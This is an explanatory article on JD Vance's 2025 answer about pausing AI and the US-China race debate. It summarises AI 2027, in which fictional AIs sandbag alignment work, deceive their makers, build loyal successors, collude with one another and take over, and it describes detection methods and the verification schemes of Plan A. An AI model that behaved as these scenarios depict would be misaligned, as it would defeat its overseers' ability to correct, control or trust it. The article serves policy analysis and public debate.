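# JD Vance on AI 2027 and whether America could pause AI development

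## The AI 2027 scenario and Vance's position on AI before the interview

On 21 May 2025, the New York Times published an interview in which columnist Ross Douthat asked US Vice President JD Vance about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Vance said he had read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause the technology if something like that began to happen. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

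Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI models, while a slowdown only reduces the speed of that development. A pause is unilateral if one country stops regardless of what its rivals do, and mutual if each country keeps to it only while the others do.

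### The authors and their method

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander, a blogger, turned the material into a story. The other authors were Eli Lifland, who tops a forecasting leaderboard at the RAND think tank, Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student.

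Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but they still call much of the result guesswork. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because from 2027 on AI speeds up AI research and past trends are no longer a guide. In the scenario, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks in about a year. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

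When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, according to a note they added to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website in November 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that when the writing began, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which Kokotajlo thought the events as likely as not. By publication, the authors' medians had moved later.

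### The plot up to the vote

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field. It focuses on AI that is good at AI research, and uses each model to help build the next. In early 2026, Agent-1 helps the company make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it otherwise would. Agent-2 triples the pace by January 2027. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which programs better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. AI 2027 still puts the speed-up at only fourfold, because experiments need computing power and each extra programmer adds less than the one before.

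In the scenario, China starts out behind, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its best company, the fictional DeepCent, trails OpenBrain by six months. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership begins to nationalize AI research and directs more than 80% of new chips to one guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, which allows China to run its own copy. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which have little effect, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

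Even after the theft, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. It has half of OpenBrain's computing power and advances at half the pace. That month, diplomats in Washington consider a treaty under which both countries could halt research if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue. The administration prefers to widen the US lead, and Chinese overtures produce no agreement.

Then OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because training has given it goals that differ from the ones its makers wrote down, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The company has only hints of this. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity detect thoughts of deception and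 takeover when its work gives no reason for them. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. If America stopped alone, according to AI 2027, China could overtake it and end up controlling the future.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would give up the two-month lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. At this point people can still switch Agent-4 off. The committee splits 6–4, and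 AI 2027 has one ending for each way the vote could go.

### How the two endings use the American lead

In the race ending, the majority votes to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader fears American power and has heard Chinese researchers make a frightening case for misalignment, so he offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public would like to negotiate. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, who agrees. A two-month lead had earlier been considered too small to risk, so it is hard to think of a lead that would have persuaded them to stop.

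AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027. Agent-5 then persuades the government and the armed forces to adopt it, using the Chinese threat as its best argument. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace between the two countries that is actually a bargain between the AIs. Their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts them down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold Agent-4 had reached. By December 2027 the American lead is gone.

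America regains its lead by concentrating its computing power. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. China suspects that its own model is also misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that does not work. China's AI later betrays it in a deal with the American AI. By 2030, the Communist Party has fallen and the United States dominates a world government.

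This happier ending includes no agreed pause. One company gives up a few months, and then the race resumes. In December 2027, diplomats debate a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but both governments choose to do nothing. In April 2028, with superintelligence already running, some people at OpenBrain beg for more time to check it but do not get any. A treaty finally comes in July 2028, after two superintelligences work out its terms.

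AI 2027 attributes the failure of the December talks more to politics than to engineering, and an appendix describes how each side could check that the other was keeping an agreement. A complete shutdown is the easiest to check, with inspectors confirming that the chips are off. But it is extremely costly, and each side would assume that the other had hidden some machines. A hidden cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research at roughly 5% of the earlier speed, which might be tolerable in a short pause but in a long one would favor whichever side cheated more successfully. Alternatively, tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are computing, provided each country let the other help design the devices and supervise their installation.

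Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending, although they think the committee was right to slow down. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects a race to superintelligence to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The group made its own proposal in July 2026, to delay superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

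AI 2027 includes an unnamed vice president, who plays no part in the committee's decision and appears only in the slowdown ending, as a candidate for president. In March 2028 he is trailing badly with a public that mostly wants AI to stop. He campaigns on how the administration kept OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence, rather than on its record of pushing AI forward. The treaty with China lifts his poll numbers. When voters ask who controls the AIs, he alludes to a group of experts and gives no details. He wins easily in November. A real vice president could take this as a hint that slowing AI down wins votes, though in the story peace with China and a fuller account of what the government had been doing also help him.

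### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, seven weeks before AI 2027 appeared, Vance set out the administration's view of AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris, on his first foreign trip in office. He said he had come to talk not about AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit, but about "AI opportunity" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). His best-known line, which heads The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Washington Times (2025) also quoted his next sentence, which said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories.

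Much of Vance's case was economic. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Anyone who holds that view has reason to be suspicious when a large AI company asks for safety rules, since the rules may hurt its smaller competitors more than the company itself. Vance also promised that AI would make workers more productive and "will never replace human beings", whereas in AI 2027 it replaces most of OpenBrain's researchers by June 2027.

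The speech was less absolute than its best-known line. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quotes Vance's caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance also asked for international regimes that would foster the technology instead of strangling it.

More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, which included a pledge on access to AI, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025), also writing for the Associated Press, interpreted Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb the risks of AI and a sign of a widening rift between the United States, Europe and China.

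### Kokotajlo on Douthat's podcast

On 15 May 2025, six days before the Times published the Vance interview, Kokotajlo was Douthat's guest on the podcast *Interesting Times*. This is the episode Vance referred to. The edited transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), begins with the small correction that Kokotajlo now guessed 2028 instead of 2027.

Douthat called the arms race with China "actually crucial" to the scenario and asked what fears would drive it. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine that both countries have superintelligence, but one keeps it locked in a box while the other uses it in its economy and military. After a year or so, the second country would completely dominate the first. If America held back, the best products on the market would be Chinese, Chinese drones would outclass the American military, and even the American nuclear deterrent might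 no longer work. If AIs promised a president that they could transform the economy in one year without regulations, or in ten years with them, he said, the president would find it very hard to turn down the faster option while China pressed ahead.

This is a strong argument against one-sided restraint, and it came from a man who had left OpenAI because he did not trust the company to handle the risks. But it concerns the use of a superintelligence that both countries already have, and it assumes that the AIs follow their owners' instructions. Kokotajlo added that nobody can easily tell an AI that follows its instructions from one that is only pretending to. The country that deploys fastest may therefore be handing its army to an AI it does not control. He also reminded Douthat that AI 2027 was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that such events would be "quite bad for humanity".

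Douthat and Kokotajlo had less to say about slowing down. Douthat thought that land, supply chains and human stubbornness would delay the robot economy by years. Kokotajlo answered that five years instead of one would not help much if the government spent all five trusting AIs that were deceiving it. Douthat doubted that politicians would ever regulate a danger they had not yet lived through. Kokotajlo agreed that people learn best from harsh experience, but feared that in this case it would come too late. Neither mentioned a treaty or a mutual pause, although in AI 2027 the Chinese leader offers one and the American president turns it down.

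## What Vance said about a pause, and the argument behind it

Douthat interviewed Vance at the US embassy to the Vatican, the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass and shortly after the pope met privately with Vance. They spent most of the hour on faith, immigration, the courts and trade. AI came up near the end and took only a few minutes.

### From bank tellers to the Pope

Douthat brought up AI by way of the Pope, who had chosen his name with Leo XIII, the pope of the industrial age, in mind. In the full recording, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), he asked Vance how likely AI was to drive an economic revolution during the Trump administration, and how much he worried about the downsides. Douthat mentioned that his last guest had been predicting imminent doom, but asked Vance to set that aside and consider how people would react to feeling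 obsolete.

Vance started with jobs, saying that people in the 1970s predicted hundreds of thousands of bank tellers would lose their work, yet there are more tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and they do slightly different and more productive work. Douthat pointed out that this implied slower change than current forecasts. Vance agreed that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He thought truck drivers might sleep more, earn more and handle the last miles of a delivery instead of staring at a highway for 13 hours. In the episode Vance had missed, Kokotajlo had told Douthat he thought such precedents would fail because, although workers who lose one job to a machine have usually found another, an AI with the full range of human abilities could do the new job too.

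Vance was gloomier about "pretty much everything noneconomic". He thought dating apps had already done more damage than people appreciate, and that young men and women were struggling to talk to each other. He feared that millions of American teenagers would get used to chatbots built to give them a dopamine rush and then find human company less satisfying, because other people have wants and needs of their own. He had discussed this with the Pope that day.

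Then he turned to security. "We could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity," he said, a world where bank accounts are no longer safe and AI has disrupted communications in space. This worried him, and he added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He had not listened to the podcast, but Douthat told him that the paper gave him the gist.

Vance didn't name AI 2027 or Kokotajlo, but there is little doubt he meant that paper, because Douthat had brought up Kokotajlo, his last guest, minutes earlier. It is unclear how closely Vance read it. He expects the job market to change slowly, so he has not accepted its timetable, whatever else he took from it.

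In his last question on AI, Douthat asked whether the US government "is capable" of taking a pause if AI "seems to be getting out of control in some way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the edited text in *AI #117*. Douthat excluded "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that makes war on humanity in the Terminator films. He was asking what the government could do after warning signs, not whether it should stop the companies immediately. Douthat had begun to mention the arms race as a difficulty when Vance answered.

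"I don't know. That's a good question," Vance said. He explained his uncertainty by asking what China would do if America paused: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" And then, he asked, "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" The automatic transcript of the recording runs the two questions together into one sentence and has "sort of enslaved".

Some headlines turned this into a warning about China, but Vance had not said that either China or America would refuse to pause. Douthat asked whether America could pause, and Vance replied with a reason why a pause might be unwise. He did not address whether a president has the legal power to halt work at private laboratories, or whether officials would recognise the moment to do it.

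Vance then turned to the Pope. He said the church was equipped to offer moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, but the American government was not, or at least not on a "full-scale" basis. He returned to the idea a year later, when Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about AI. Vance said that if "we make it through this successfully", it would be largely because the Pope and the church had provided that leadership, according to Zeale's *Vance calls Pope Leo's new encyclical very profound*. In the encyclical, Leo asked for restraint that does not stop progress, according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026).

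### The race argument, step by step

Vance was speaking off the cuff and did not lay out an argument. The one his questions imply goes roughly like this:

1. If the United States pauses, China may carry on.
2. Whichever country carries on gains decisive power over the other.
3. Chinese dominance would be worse than the risk of carrying on.
4. So it is unsafe for the United States to pause alone.

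The claim that China may carry on is hard to dispute, because it is only about a possibility. The other claims need evidence, starting with how far ahead America is. If a country pauses for less time than its lead, it will still be ahead, or at worst tied, when it starts again.

Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck in The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'* that America was "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. But he said six months is a lifetime in AI and that if China caught up, America might never have an edge again. He compared falling behind to carrying muskets against M-16s. Still, by his estimate, a three-month pause would use up at most a quarter of the lead.

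Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, put the lead in models lower. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), from November of that year, he said he thought the best Chinese models were about six months behind, where a year or two earlier he would have said one or two years. But he thought China was years behind in chips. About 75% of the world's high-end computing power for AI was in the United States or run by American companies, against about 15% for China. Huawei's best chip was 60 to 70% as good as one Nvidia had released in 2022, and Huawei would make several hundred thousand of them in 2025, while Nvidia shipped 7 million chips. Kahl concluded that export controls had given America more time.

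A country with five times the computing power could hope to make up a few months lost to a pause. Kahl distinguished the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy, through the armed forces and around the world. Those other races could continue with existing models during a pause in building more capable ones. America was already behind in factories, where China installed 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000.

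This arithmetic assumes that a month is worth about the same whenever it comes. If AI speeds up research as sharply as it does in AI 2027, a follower six months behind may never catch up. A serious warning sign is also most likely to appear during that speedup. The race argument is strongest here, because the moment Douthat asked about could be when America would lose the most by pausing.

### Whether China wants the same thing

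A year after the Vance interview, while President Trump and Xi Jinping were meeting in Beijing, Douthat (2026) put the question to Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*. Chan doubted there was a single race. He said American companies were betting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually everything a person can do at a computer, and on superintelligence after that. Beijing wanted models that were cheap to run, widely used and built into robots, partly because China's workforce is shrinking. Some founders of Chinese AI companies talked like their American counterparts, but Chan did not think China's leaders shared their belief.

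Chan's best evidence was that Beijing had turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Trump allowed their sale to China. The H200 was better than any chip China could previously buy legally, and Chan argued that a government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as possible while sales were still allowed. He also doubted that China had a secret programme, because it would need too much energy and construction for the United States to miss.

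If Chan is right, an American pause would not hand superintelligence to a rival that is trying hard to build it. But the refusal of the chips can be read another way. Chan himself attributed it to Beijing's wish not to depend on American suppliers, and a patient competitor would want that independence too. China also would not have to race to overtake a country that had stopped. Chinese companies would presumably keep improving their models, but more slowly, because some of them train on the outputs of American models.

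Douthat raised the hawks' argument that if superintelligence is two to six years away, a lead of three to six months over an authoritarian government could matter enormously. Chan answered that nobody can know the timeline. He thought people had exaggerated the danger of China reaching AGI first and, until recently, underestimated cyberattacks and biological weapons. He agreed that even a few months' head start was useful against cyberattacks, because America could test its own systems before China had a comparable model, so he wanted to keep the export controls. But he objected to using the race as a reason to go without basic safeguards, and gave Vance's Paris speech as an example.

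### What the winner would control

Most analysts fear something less extreme than being "enslaved." Kahl worried that Chinese models would spread censorship and surveillance, and that the leader in AI would build better missiles, drones and ships. Christopher Chivvis, his interviewer, objected that most of this was important but not catastrophic, whereas some risks of unregulated AI were. Kahl replied that a weaker America might fail to deter a war over Taiwan, which would also be a catastrophe.

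Even if Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control of AI, an assumption that favors Vance, the choice depends on which is more likely. Douthat's question supposed that AI seemed to be getting out of control. Evidence of that makes continuing development more dangerous but leaves the danger from China about the same. Vance did not indicate how much evidence would change his mind.

The race argument also depends on the assumption that the winner will control its AI, which Kokotajlo doubted. He told Douthat that companies train these systems instead of designing them, so they can't write the goal into a line of code. They reward good results and add some training in honesty, but can punish only the lies they catch. A call-centre worker has similar incentives and may seem to want to solve a customer's problem while mostly wanting whatever their pay depends on.

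Kokotajlo said that, as things stood, an obedient AI would obey the chief executive of the company that built it. He expected the White House to force the company to share control, which would create something like an oligarchy unless Congress or the public had a say over the AI's goals. An American victory could therefore leave most Americans with very little power, though many would surely still prefer it to a Chinese victory.

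Losing control of AI would threaten Beijing too. Kahl described the Chinese Communist Party as "obsessed with control" and saw no reason why it would want an AI running amok. The race argument does not apply to a pause that China also observes. Mowshowitz took Vance's answer as an opening bid for such a pause, and Kokotajlo's group later based its AI 2040: Plan A on the United States and China being open with each other about their AI research, according to Lawfare.

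Neither Kahl nor Chan expected such a deal soon. Kahl said inspectors can count bombers on a runway, but AI will be in everything. Chan thought neither government trusted the other enough to let its inspectors in, and wanted to begin with talks on safety. But he could imagine a disaster so frightening that each country would stop of its own accord. If he is right that America would notice a secret Chinese AGI programme, it should also notice a large enough breach of a pause, though smaller breaches would be harder to spot.

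### Three versions of the choice

Whether a country chooses to pause or race depends heavily on what it thinks a race will lead to. In this example, two countries each make that choice without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

| Outcome for the country choosing | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Any race ends in loss of control |
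|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| It pauses alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

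In the assurance game, each country would rather pause together than win alone. If the other country pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If every race ends in loss of control, racing is never the better choice, because it scores 0 whatever the other country does, while pausing scores 4 if the other country also pauses.

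Vance's first question, whether China would pause too, is in effect about *p*. The answer matters in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where America would race either way. This reads a lot into an improvised remark, but someone who wants to know what China would do before deciding is at least not saying that America should race regardless.

The risk of disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, except that any race, by one country or both, has a probability *r* of ending in loss of control, which gives everyone 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *r*), which is less than the 3 from a mutual pause once *r* is above one quarter. Pausing becomes the better choice when *p*, the probability that the other country pauses, is greater than (1 − *r*)/(3*r*). At a 40% risk, a country should pause if it thinks the other is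 more likely than not to do the same. At a 50% risk, it should pause if it thinks that chance is more than one in three. Two governments that agree about everything except *r* could therefore reach opposite decisions.

Checking for cheating helps even when racing is tempting. Suppose the countries play the original prisoner's dilemma every month, and each resumes racing for good once it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first month, by getting 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every month after that, so it is worse off by the end of the second month. This argument fails if one undetected month of racing is enough to win outright, which people who expect very fast progress fear.

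### How much safety a lead can buy

Countries can also race with more or less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level that team chose, and an unsafe AI is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team values winning safely at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win no better than disaster.

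In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected payoff if it does so. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *d* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently if *s* is more than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety up to *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to cut safety and overtake.

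Suppose that full safety would take a year and that America is six months ahead, so *d* is 0.5. If *e* is 1, the highest safety level America can choose and still win is 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If *e* is 0.5, it can choose full safety and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same *e*, but this calculation uses the follower's. On these assumptions, China's fear of an American victory limits how cautious America can be, but Vance spoke only of America's fear of a Chinese victory.

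In the full model, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, so can knowing more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has reason to cut corners. Openness may therefore not calm a race, although an inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning how good its owner's research is.

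## How safety advocates and critics responded

### Readings of Vance's answer

People who worry about AI disagreed about whether Vance's answer was good news. Mowshowitz, who had condemned the Paris speech, thought it was. He criticized Vance's views on jobs, calling the bank-teller example a "zombie argument", but described Vance's thoughts on AI as "remarkably good" and much better than he would have expected.

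Mowshowitz granted that a unilateral pause is a lot to ask of anyone who takes the stakes seriously and thinks the race is close. He suggested that America could instead build a large enough lead to pause without falling behind, or get China to pause as well. He took Vance to mean that he would pause if it was necessary and China did the same, and he accepted this as an opening position as long as America was willing to ask China. This reading seems generous, since Vance had said he didn't know and gave no hint that he planned to approach China.

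SE Gyges, a critic of AI 2027, argued that if the scenario was meant to make people like Vance take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, because Vance had read it and still thought a pause might make America lose the race. Gyges blamed the storytelling. Most of the drama comes from the arms race, and only the American AI ever has a chance of turning out well, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same job.

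In the online discussion that followed, one reader called this uncharitable. The reader argued that American officials had been competing with China for more than a decade and usually responded to a new technology by going faster, so getting a vice president to find a pause even conceivable was already a big success for a single piece of writing. The reply was that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will never choose to pause. Another defender of AI 2027 pointed out that China ends up with a misaligned AI in both endings, whether or not America slows down. But in the slowdown ending America loses its whole lead within weeks, so a careful reader could still come away with Vance's question.

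Vance brought up AI 2027 himself while listing things that worried him, so it had alarmed him at least somewhat. But Douthat introduced the arms race into the question about a pause, and nobody knows how Vance would have answered if he had never read the paper.

### Whether the scenarios feed the race

Other critics thought such scenarios could do wider harm. Some feared that dramatic timelines would encourage reckless acceleration in the name of winning, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the AI Futures Project's next scenario, told the group that it was reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China. He would have preferred the group to say that no one can win this race, because whoever finishes first loses control of the AI.

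Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that Ngo might be right. He said his group wrote about the race because people in Washington already thought in those terms, and it wanted to show them a way out. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) sided with the group, although he had opposed the race framing for years. He expected most people to dismiss a plan as unrealistic if it played down the distrust between the United States and China. The drawback of this approach is that a busy official can accept the part about China and forget the part about losing control.

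### The moving dates

AI 2027 also lost credibility when its authors changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 at publication to 2030 in late 2025. eWeek reported a revised outlook in which AI does research autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence arrives around 2034.

Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist who had dismissed the scenario as fiction from the start, felt vindicated. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he complained that America had built its national policy and much of its economy around an idea that nobody had properly analysed. He thought such scenarios were practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which want investors to believe that human-level AI is close. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was furious and felt the authors had misled him. In June 2026 Krishnan announced,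 without giving a reason, that he would leave the post at the end of the month, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

Krishnan had some grounds for complaint. AI 2027 gave a wide range of dates, but its title named one year, which by then was already earlier than its authors' medians. Marcus's larger claim is weaker, because Vance's Paris speech came before AI 2027 was published.

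The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo changed his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Coding agents had improved faster than either man expected.

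In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly further. Its simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that they work twice as fast as they would without AI, a gain of 1, and that the gain doubles every five months. He thinks an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

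That result depends heavily on the starting speed-up from AI, which is hard to measure. In a study by METR, a group that tests AI systems, programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought these figures were too low. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 4 times as fast. With the other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

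The August update also puts real progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). That is only about a year later than in the story. Kokotajlo had agreed with Marcus about this decade, but only briefly.

In AI 2027, China's leadership starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project concedes that this prediction seems to have been wrong. It still thinks China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. On one combined measure of ability, Chinese models are about four months behind, though the group suspects the real gap is larger. All this fits Kyle Chan's view that Beijing is not racing towards superintelligence in the way many Americans imagine.

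### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its fullest answer to what to do about China. Unlike *AI 2027*, the scenario is a recommendation. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the writers let America make good choices but tried to have every other country behave believably, even when that meant working against America.

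Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this scenario. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare. Under Plan D, America races at full speed. Under Plan C, it uses a few months of its lead to work on safety. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from stricter export controls to sabotage or even missile strikes. Plan S shuts down advanced AI development. Plan A is a verified agreement with China, which the new president pursues in 2029.

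The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then track down the existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI improve up to a common ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved.

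People living through the scenario would hardly experience it as a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend.

The authors don't want to wait much longer than this, because they expect any deal to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites two nuclear agreements as examples. Russia suspended New START, its treaty with America, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also, in time, let someone train a dangerous AI on a few scattered machines that no inspector could find.

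### How each side would check the other

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order chipmakers to sell only to licensed buyers and send inspectors to check that they complied. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the rest. The authors estimate that inspectors would account for 98.5% of the chips. They assume that China hides the other 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous AI it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

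Data centres that answer customers' questions would work much as they do today, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training new models. Training would take place in separate centres, with inspectors from America, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies would have to publish everything about their research except the models' weights. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous methods instead of relying on a regulator.

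The monitoring equipment is not ready, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% on the price of each new data centre. If Kokotajlo is right about 2028, the equipment needs to be built before there is a treaty that requires it.

This plan doesn't require the American and Chinese governments to trust each other, but both have to believe in the danger. America has to restrain itself while it is ahead, and China has to recognise that it is behind, which would make an enforced tie attractive to Beijing. The authors think China would also share Washington's worries about social disruption and the loss of control.

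### Would the deal hold?

America and China would keep making chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, they would race with far more computing power than they had at the start. The authors therefore propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's new data centres. Both would have access to kill switches. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

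In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calls the extra computing power "dry tinder". In the scenario, it grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate from the scenario's authors that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI research about five times faster. A burst that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of three times faster, which would make the same burst last about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

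Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds its fire to avoid retaliation. If China caught America cheating and reasoned the same way, it would spare the American data centres to save its own, and America would win by cheating. Retaliation would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, and a few days of hesitation could be fatal. He suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to strike automatically, but that would give AI the kind of power the authors want to withhold until about 2040. His other idea is to freeze the building of chips and improve the software slowly. That would leave less computing power for a race, though the authors see safety advantages in relying on bigger computers.

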